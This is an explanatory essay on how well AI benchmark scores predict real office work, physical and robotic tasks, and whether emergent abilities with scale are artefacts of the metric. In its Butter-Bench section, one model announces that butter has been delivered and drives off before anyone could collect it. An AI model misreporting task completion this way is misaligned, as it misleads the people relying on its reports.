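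A logistic curve through October's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour. Two points are too few to test whether the curve fits, but both horizons are far shorter than METR's tasks would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that at 80% success, horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but better data would probably still show a large gap.

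Missing context is one reason benchmark scores can overstate how well a model will do real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are new to them, so a two-hour task is one that takes a newcomer two hours. An employee may finish a job in two hours only because they have spent years learning the code, the customers and what went wrong before. The same job would take a newcomer longer, so for a model without that knowledge it is a longer task by METR's measure.

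Real work also requires judgments of quality that no program can make quickly. Developers can train models by trial and error on mathematics and code because a computer can check each attempt, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. The best designs had improved within a year, though, from clearly below the staff's bar to borderline.

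Errors also add up over a long job. If a job has 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of jobs (0.99 to the power of 50), and a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36%. A test of single steps would show these two models only one point apart. This calculation doesn't apply to agents that notice and fix their mistakes, which is why Epoch AI's finding about models preferring their own output is worrying. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI had needed a person to step in at least once.

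### What employers and regulators can expect

An employer can be fairly confident that a model with a much higher score across many benchmarks will do more useful work than its predecessor. OpenAI's delegated tasks, the freelance projects and METR's pilot all support this. The employer should be much less confident about how much more useful work the model will do, and even less confident about how it will do on any particular task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

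A model can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task takes an employee three hours, checking the model's attempt takes half an hour, and the employee starts again whenever it fails. With a 23% success rate, the average time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours, only slightly less than doing the task without the model. With a 46% success rate, it is 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. Even at that higher rate, the saving disappears if checking takes 1.4 hours, so the employer needs to know how hard mistakes are to spot as well as how often they happen.

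Testing the model on a sample of the company's own tasks is better than consulting another leaderboard. Even 30 tasks give a rough estimate, since 24 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Detecting rare disasters takes far more testing. After 30 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 in a row.

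Low success rates at ordinary work are little reassurance to regulators who worry about misuse. A client needs the first delivery to be good, but someone attacking a computer system can try repeatedly and can usually tell when an attempt has worked. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88%. Repeated attempts help less if a model always fails at certain tasks, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon. Still, a computer can often check whether a hack has worked, so a jump in cybersecurity scores is more likely to carry over to the real world than a jump in graphic design scores.

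## Physical tasks and the objection from embodiment

Office work is only part of what people do for a living. Nurses lift patients and plumbers reach behind boilers, and no benchmark made of text covers either. People who doubt that AI is generally intelligent often raise this, but they may be making any of three claims:

1. Text benchmarks leave out physical skill.
2. A system without physical skill isn't generally intelligent.
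3. A system without a body can't understand what its words refer to.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, knowingly left physical skill out of their definition of AGI. Tests on robots can show how much text benchmarks miss. They help less in deciding whether general intelligence requires physical skill, because that depends mostly on what "general intelligence" means. They provide very little evidence about understanding, since a robot might pick up cups reliably without understanding the word "cup".

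### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have made people so good at seeing and moving that both feel effortless. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is much newer and feels hard because we aren't very good at it. If he is right, exams mostly test skills that come easily to machines.

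Almost nobody disputes that text benchmarks leave out physical skill. Evolution is one explanation for why models handle text better than physical tasks, and a shortage of physical data is another. The internet holds trillions of words but few records of what a hand does when it turns a key. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model trained on about 5,300 hours of demonstrations, which is roughly what a person awake for 16 hours a day lives through in 11 months. If the shortage of data is the main problem, the gap between text and physical skill should shrink as developers collect more.

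### World models and physically limited people

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, comes closest to defending the claim that general intelligence requires physical competence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that intelligent agents need a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how their own actions will affect it. An agent with such a model can test a plan before acting. Infants build their world models largely by watching, and LeCun thinks these models are why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

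He thinks text contains too little information to produce a good world model. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in all. A large language model's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. People born blind receive none of this visual data and grow up no less intelligent.

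The usual reply is that some people can barely move and are fully intelligent. Stephen Hawking, for example, did physics for decades while almost completely paralysed. His case seems decisive against requiring physical skill, but it doesn't refute LeCun's argument, because Hawking could still predict what would happen to a cup pushed off a table. LeCun also doesn't insist on a body and has allowed that a simulated environment might be enough.

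Someone who thinks of general intelligence as breadth could still count physical tasks as part of that breadth. They would then have to explain why being unable to do those tasks counts against a language model but not against a paralysed person.

### Symbol grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic argument about meaning in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would look up each word and find only more Chinese words, without ever learning what any of them meant. Harnad argued that a system that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its words mean something only to the people who read them.

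His solution was to connect some basic words to the ability to pick out the things they name. Other words can then get their meaning from combinations of these basic words. A system that can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise the first zebra it sees.

One reply is that ordinary text carries far more information about the world than a dictionary does. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained only on text. So the model had learned something like a map. Harnad could answer that a map doesn't represent any real place until somebody connects it to that place.

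Many models now have such a connection because they take in images and video and can control machines. Harnad's dictionary analogy therefore no longer describes them very well. The philosopher John Searle considered this reply in 1980 and answered that a camera would only supply more symbols to manipulate. No success rate on a robot could refute Searle's argument, so the measurements below cannot settle that dispute.

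### Questions about physical scenes

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBench*, tested 18 models on 6,092 questions about robots at work, drawn largely from real recordings. The models had to identify objects and viewpoints, plan long tasks, and say why an attempt had failed. They also had to choose where a robot should grip an object, how it should move and where it should stand. The current results include models released in 2026:

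| Skill | Best model | People | GPT-5.4 without the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the scene | 67% | 74% | 27% |
| Choosing where to grip, move or stand | 86% | 83% | 26% |
| Diagnosing a badly executed movement | 44% | 47% | 12% |
| Diagnosing a faulty plan | 81% | 81% | 33% |
| Planning a long task | 79% | 55% | 74% |

The best model differs from row to row. People scored well above the best model on some basic perception tasks, such as questions about which camera or viewpoint an image came from (79% versus 54%).

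The planning row is odd because GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the images (74%) than with them (71%), and both scores beat the human one. An AI judge compared each plan with a reference plan, step by step, so people may have lost marks for describing sensible plans in other words. Still, the result supports the reply that text carries a lot of practical knowledge, since a model can write a plausible plan without images of the kitchen. Images mattered more when the instruction was indirect, such as "I'm thirsty", raising GPT-5.4's score on those tasks from 39% to 51%.

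A model can answer questions about a scene well and still move badly in it. In *MotorMind* (2026), which used 240 questions about robot manipulation, every model was weakest at choosing the next action, with scores from 19% to 60%. Models were better at judging whether the last action had helped.

### Fetching the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by having them control a small wheeled robot to deliver butter around a building. The robot had no arms and could steer itself to any point on a map, so the models needed almost no motor skill. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

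The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of runs, while people succeeded in 95%. Three models found the delivered packages every time. In another task, the recipient had moved from the marked spot, and the robot was supposed to notice and ask where they were. No model ever did this, though every person did. Grok 4 once announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up.

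These failures had more to do with reading maps and social behavior than with dexterity, so they show a gap in practical judgment that an exam would probably miss too. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Sharrock and colleagues also concluded that extra training for robotics didn't help, because Gemini ER 1.5, a robotics version of Gemini, scored only 27%. With 30 runs per model, that is 8 successes against 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

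### Robot arms

In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot directly. At each turn the model received camera images and named the positions it wanted the grippers to reach, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra attempted each of the 42 tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark 50 times. It succeeded in 22.5% of trials on average, more than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same set-up.

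| RoboDojo task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra ranks first only because of its score on the open-ended instructions. Without them, its average would be 20.4%, behind DM0.5's 23.7%. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and the robot models did not. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained Astra, so people outside the company can't tell how much robot data it was trained on.

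The pattern is close to the one Moravec described. In 40% of trials, Astra solved an equation by arranging objects, which no robot model ever did. It built a tower in 2% of trials, while the best robot model for that task did so in 79%. In a tile game, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, while one robot model completed it 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), however, Astra succeeded in 40% of real-world trials without any demonstrations. It reliably picked things up and put them down, but failed some of the more constrained tasks every time. In simulated tasks that required exact alignment and turning, it succeeded in 11.1% of trials.

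Part of the difficulty is what a model can sense. On five simulated tasks involving touch, Astra succeeded in 14% of trials with camera images alone. Adding pictures from touch sensors raised this to 30%, and replacing those pictures with text descriptions of the measured forces raised it to 50%. For a model that learned mostly from text, numbers may be easier to use than an unfamiliar kind of image.

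Specialised robot models have the opposite weakness: they can do well in familiar settings but often fail in new ones. Zhou and colleagues cite a success rate of 83.9% for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on a benchmark that varies the scenes of a popular older one. Guo and colleagues tested π0.5 on a different benchmark, with 50 simulated tasks in randomly varied scenes, without training it on that benchmark first. It succeeded in 1.4% of trials. The best existing robot model and Qwen3.8-27B, a general model for images and text, both reached 10.8%. Guo and colleagues' own model, nanoAstra, reached 17.8%.

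Even these figures overstate how well the models perform, because the simulator pauses while a model computes its next move. When Guo and colleagues kept the simulator running during computation, nanoAstra's success rate fell to between 11% and 13%. A general model that reasons at length is much slower, and one version of Qwen took about a minute to produce 1.4 seconds of movement.

### Driverless cars

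Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, a far bigger test of physical skill than any robot benchmark. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles up to June, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

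Independent researchers have also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had paused them before, after similar incidents in May, but its corrections evidently hadn't solved the problem.

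The crash record and the ban are compatible because closures make up a tiny share of all miles. A car can handle them badly and still have an excellent average, just as a composite score can hide a missing ability. Human drivers also enter closures, and it would help to know how often. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so its past record may not reflect how today's cars drive. Remote staff can also step in when a car gets stuck, so the safety record partly reflects their work.

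Waymo shows that AI can do a demanding physical job more safely than people under most conditions, so Moravec's paradox isn't a permanent barrier. Waymo's success is much weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because the company built and equipped its system for driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that cameras alone aren't enough.

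### Whether benchmark scores predict physical success

The most direct test comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*. They took nine open models that handle images and text, gave each the same small add-on for producing movements, and trained them all on the same robot data. They then compared each model's average on general benchmarks with its success in three simulators. The ranges below are rough 95% intervals for nine models:

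| Simulator | Correlation with general benchmarks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| CALVIN | 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| SimplerEnv | −0.36 | −0.83 to 0.40 |
| LIBERO | −0.19 | −0.76 to 0.54 |

The two negative correlations could easily be chance. The positive one comes mostly from a gap between two groups of models, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The six Qwen models completed between 3.9 and 4.1 tasks in a row on CALVIN, with the smallest doing best, and the other three models completed between 3.1 and 3.5. Those three were also tested on different general benchmarks, and the researchers used their own judgment to lower their scores.

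General training did help, though. Three of the models completed between 1.1 and 1.8 tasks in a row on CALVIN when they started from random weights, compared with 3.5 to 4.1 when they started from their pretrained weights. A model seems to need broad knowledge of images and text to control a robot well, but among models that have this knowledge, benchmark scores are a poor guide to which will do best.

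Questions about physical scenes may better predict success at physical tasks. RoboBench reports a correlation of 0.88 between scores on questions about objects and success on the CALVIN robot tasks. But that figure is based on only a handful of models and is the highest of the correlations for several skills, so it is probably too high.

All these correlations involve small models of similar ability, which tends to hide a relationship. The link may be stronger across generations, as it is for office work. GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.5 at mathematics and about 25 times as successful on RoboDojo. Nobody has run enough leading models on the same physical tasks to calculate that correlation, and none of these studies used a text-only battery.

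Developers can also improve a model's physical skill without improving its other abilities. Guo and colleagues built nanoAstra from a general model that succeeded in 3.2% of the simulated tasks when it answered without reasoning first. Robot training raised this to 17.8%. The model's score on MMMU, a test of academic questions with images, fell from 58.6% to 53.1%, even though the team had mixed ordinary questions into the training to prevent such a drop. This looks more like separate abilities than a single one. However, extra training in one area often damages others, and the model kept most of its general knowledge.

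## Sudden jumps with scale and the choice of metric

GPT-6 Astra's much higher score than GPT-5.5 on the RoboDojo robot tasks may not reflect a new ability. The score counts only completed tasks, and GPT-5.5 may have been getting most of the way through many of them. The same doubt applies to the jumps that researchers see when they train larger versions of one model, which they have studied much more closely.

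### Three jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the definition of emergence that most people use. An ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They compare the sudden rise from chance performance to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

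Three of their cases show how widely the scale can vary:

| Task | First model to beat chance | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored at chance on it when given one solved example. GPT-3's developers suspected this was because the model reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training one that reads in both directions. That turned out to be unnecessary, because PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, beat chance once Google scaled it up from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

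Many more cases come from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of the tasks by hand, labelling 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and the rest as flat or irregular. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jump. Arithmetic tasks were emergent less often than the famous examples might suggest, and analogy tasks more often.

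### Thresholds and training recipes

The table does not show how much computing each ability needs, as a small recent model illustrates. The company Pleias trained Baguettotron, which has 321 million parameters, on about 200 billion tokens. This took about 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly an 800th of what GPT-3 took. *SYNTH* (2025), the announcement of Baguettotron's training data, reports that the model was consistently beating chance on MMLU within the first two hours of training. According to Pleias' *Baguettotron*, the finished model came close to Qwen-0.6B, which is about twice its size.

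Other small models score much lower despite more training compute. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) includes MMLU results for the SmolLM2 family. The 360-million-parameter version was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which took some 22 times as many operations as training Baguettotron, yet it scored 25.0%, exactly chance. The 1.7-billion-parameter version was trained on 11 trillion tokens and scored 50.1%. Anyone who had seen only the SmolLM2 results would have placed the threshold between those two sizes.

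The main difference is probably the training text. Pleias used other models to turn 50,000 Wikipedia articles into exercises with worked reasoning, while most models learn largely from web pages. The comparison favors Baguettotron in some ways. The models that wrote its training data took a lot of computing themselves, and exercises are closer to exam questions than web pages are. Baguettotron also writes out its reasoning before it answers. But these advantages all come from how people trained and used the model, which the threshold seems to depend on.

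The contrast is even greater for addition. Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest possible model that could add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. One agent's model had 6,080 parameters and the other's had 1,644. These models can only add, whereas GPT-3 learned addition as a by-product of learning to predict text. So we can infer very little about how hard addition is from the fact that GPT-3 started to add at 13 billion parameters.

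Wei and colleagues made the same point in 2022. They pointed to 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 didn't, although PaLM took slightly less computing to train. They also noted that extra training on written instructions at first helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon made it work with an 11-billion-parameter model.

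The jumps within a single family of models are still just as real, but anyone who reports a threshold should also name the models' training recipe.

### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the metric can make a model's steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

Their derivation starts with the error on each token of the answer. Suppose this loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

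loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative

The probability given to the right token is then

p = exp(−loss)

It rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

An alternative metric is edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. Ignoring additions and deletions, its average is

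edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

Edit distance falls in a straight line as p rises, but accuracy doesn't rise in one:

| p | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Edit distance, 5 tokens | Edit distance, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 7.8% | 0.6% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 16.8% | 2.8% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | 10.7% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 34.9% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
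| 0.95 | 77.4% | 59.9% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Accuracy on ten-token answers rises by less than 3 percentage points when p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, but by 32 points when p goes from 0.7 to 0.9. Edit distance falls by two tokens both times. The effect is stronger for longer answers, so accuracy in the five-token column rises more evenly.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a 1 may get two digits wrong at once. If errors always occurred together, an answer would be either all right or all wrong, and accuracy would equal p, with no sharpening. Real models presumably fall somewhere between this case and independence.

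GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit the formula surprisingly well, though. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for the versions with about 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If accuracy is p^L, the whole answer's loss is the negative logarithm of accuracy, or 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. Taking the smallest version's exact size, 6.7 billion, the first two values imply that loss falls in proportion to N^−0.91, which predicts 79% accuracy at 175 billion parameters. The agreement is partly luck, because rounding in the 1% figure alone could move the prediction between 71% and 87%. Still, a steady fall in loss would produce about the same jump from 8% to 80%.

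On this fit, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss on sums almost in half, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that it cuts the loss on ordinary text by only about 5%. Part of the gap must arise because sums have one right answer and text doesn't. The choice of metric explains why the improvement in addition looks sudden, but not why it is so fast.

Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because the answer is a single letter, so L is 1. The mark for a question changes from wrong to right when the correct letter becomes the model's top choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes such a score as the probability that an underlying quantity exceeds a threshold.

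Whether a whole benchmark then jumps depends on how much its questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that scaling up a model raises the right letter's average lead over the most probable wrong letter from −10 to +10 percentage points. If the leads vary between questions with a standard deviation of only 2 points, practically every answer switches from wrong to right. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the share of right answers rises from 31% to 69%. The threshold can therefore explain a very sharp jump only when most questions are about equally hard for the models, which seems doubtful for a benchmark as varied as MMLU.

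### Too few questions to see progress

A small test makes the flat part of the curve look flatter. In the table above, a model with p at 0.5 gets 0.1% of ten-token answers right, but a test with 100 questions can only give scores in whole percentages. The chance that this model gets every question wrong is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If it gets one right by luck, its score of 1% is ten times its true accuracy.

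Raising p to 0.6 makes the model about six times as accurate, but it still has a 55% chance of scoring zero on the same test. A researcher who sees two zeros may conclude that neither model can do the task and that the larger one is no better. The researcher would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer from a model with 0.1% accuracy.

### Testing the explanation

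Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as the models grew. Scoring the same outputs by edit distance showed a much smoother improvement. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was more accurate than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

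Berti and colleagues object that the edit-distance curves still have irregularities and that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. An answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit, but it is off by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 10,000, an answer of 9,999 is off by only one but gets the worst possible score. Berti and colleagues also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues used a logarithmic axis for the larger test, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

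The objection about meaning is fair, but edit distance can show that the smaller models' outputs were already improving even if it is a poor measure of mathematical skill. The objection about the axis is stronger. A smooth curve on a logarithmic axis shows that small models were making progress, but the largest model was still far more useful for arithmetic.

Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results for models they couldn't query themselves. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases of emergence. Only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. Their account predicts this pattern, because both metrics turn gradual improvement into all-or-nothing marks. The 92% would be weaker evidence if nearly all BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway, so it needs to be compared with their share among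 tasks that improved smoothly. However, BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, so jumps could also have appeared under the others.

They also produced jumps where nobody had reported any, in models that process images. One set of networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. In another experiment, models learned to classify handwritten characters, and their accuracy rose steadily with size. When the researchers counted only cases where a model classified several characters in a row correctly, the rise became sharp.

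These experiments show that the choice of metric is enough to produce a jump, but they can't show that it produced all the jumps seen in language models. Some of those jumps could still reflect sudden changes in ability.

### What the emergence score misses

Some of the BIG-Bench evidence relies on a formula for detecting jumps, which came from the benchmark's creators. It takes the scores of models in order of size:

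emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring models)

The result is negative if the model with the lowest score is larger than the model with the highest score. A large positive result means the total rise is much larger than a typical step, as when almost all of the rise comes at once.

Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100, and give an example of what this leaves out. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a benchmark, a total rise of 85 points. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the median of their squares is 100, whose square root is 10. Dividing 85 by 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call a rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

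GPT-3's results on MMLU, three scores near 25% followed by 43.9%, also fall short of the threshold of 100, with an emergence score of about 17. The small models were all guessing, but random differences of about a point between them kept the score far below 100. The score therefore depends at least as much on a flat start as on a large jump.

This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that at most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence according to the formula. It doesn't affect the 92% figure, which came from hand-assigned labels.

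Readers can also make the opposite error and treat a chance jump as real. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations in which to look for a jump (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million). Some will show one by chance, so a single striking graph is weak evidence until someone replicates the result.

### Improvement beneath a flat score

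Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric in 2022. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped, and measured the loss on the right answers as well as the usual score. On all six, the loss improved among small models whose scores were still close to chance. Both sides agree, then, that a model can improve while its score stays flat.

They didn't think this explained everything. On three tasks in which the model writes out an answer, the jump remained under every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by showing that a metric can give partial credit and still be sharp. In their simulation, ROUGE-L-Sum, one of those partial-credit metrics, drops steeply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%.

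The improving loss also may not mean that a model is getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, Wei and colleagues compared the probabilities of right and wrong options. These moved together until the scale at which accuracy rose sharply, and then separated. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden improvement. In the two largest models, the gap between right and wrong options began to widen only when the model's general skill at predicting text had passed a certain level, which was also where accuracy rose sharply.

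On multiple-choice questions, a falling loss on the right answer doesn't establish that the model was making progress on the task, because the model may have been assigning higher probability to the wrong options too. That can happen if it has learned what answers in that style look like but not which one is right. The gap between right and wrong options is a better measure, and on these tasks it did appear late.

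### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge the metric argument most directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested them on 12 benchmarks repeatedly during training, and plotted each score against pretraining loss instead of model size. Scores from models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model that had trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

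On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with metrics that have no all-or-nothing step. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option, which stayed near 25% until the loss reached the same threshold, and then rose. Each question has four options, so an average of 25% is chance level, and this metric showed no gradual progress before the threshold.

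The other metric was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that some of LaMDA's jumps disappear under this metric. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score did improve before the threshold. But they explain that a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions, just by becoming less overconfident. A model that puts 100% on option A for every four-option question is right a quarter of the time, with a score of 0, and wrong three quarters of the time, with a score of 2, so it averages 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75.

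Caution alone can therefore account for any improvement down to 0.75. Du and colleagues think this happened in the LaMDA results, where they calculate that only the largest model beat random guessing. They had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the numbers, so this part of the reply is less certain than their own experiment.

Scores on many MMLU subjects begin to rise at the same threshold. Models learning to answer with a letter doesn't seem to explain this, because RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, showed no threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that the difference is difficulty, since RACE provides the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

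Scores climb gradually after the bend in the curve rather than leaping. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the experiment's own training text and tokenization, so it can't be carried over to other models. The experiment also scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the metric could still explain the threshold there. For MMLU and C-Eval, however, the experiment rules out a harsh metric as the only cause of the flat part of the curve. Someone who extrapolated from the flat part would have missed the rise, whichever metric they used.

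Abrupt changes also occur within single training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small models as they learned tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed tiny for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. This probability is a continuous measure on a single token, so p^L can't explain the jump. But the jump occurs during the training of one model, on one example, and its timing varies between runs, so it doesn't follow that finished models of increasing size will also show a jump.

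By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. The study covered 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't trigger a jump, but poor evidence against jumps within a model family, because the size at which a jump occurs depends on the training recipe. If a hundred families each jump at a different size, their average score rises gradually.

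### Tasks that need every step right

Another reply accepts all of Schaeffer and colleagues' mathematics. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. With training, the height the athlete can jump increases gradually, while the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply. Measuring height gives a smoother graph, but an athlete who can jump only 90 centimetres still can't clear the hurdle.

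Barak argues that many real tasks are like this, especially those that require reasoning, because one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. A program with one misplaced symbol may not run, and a false step invalidates a proof. If a task has 20 steps and a model can't recover from mistakes, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of tasks. At 90% it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Partial credit would make this improvement look gradual, but an answer with only 18 of the 20 steps correct would be worth little.

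For tasks where a nearly correct answer is useless, exact match measures what people care about, and the jump in usefulness is real even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly. Other tasks tolerate small errors. A translation with one clumsy phrase, for example, is still worth having.

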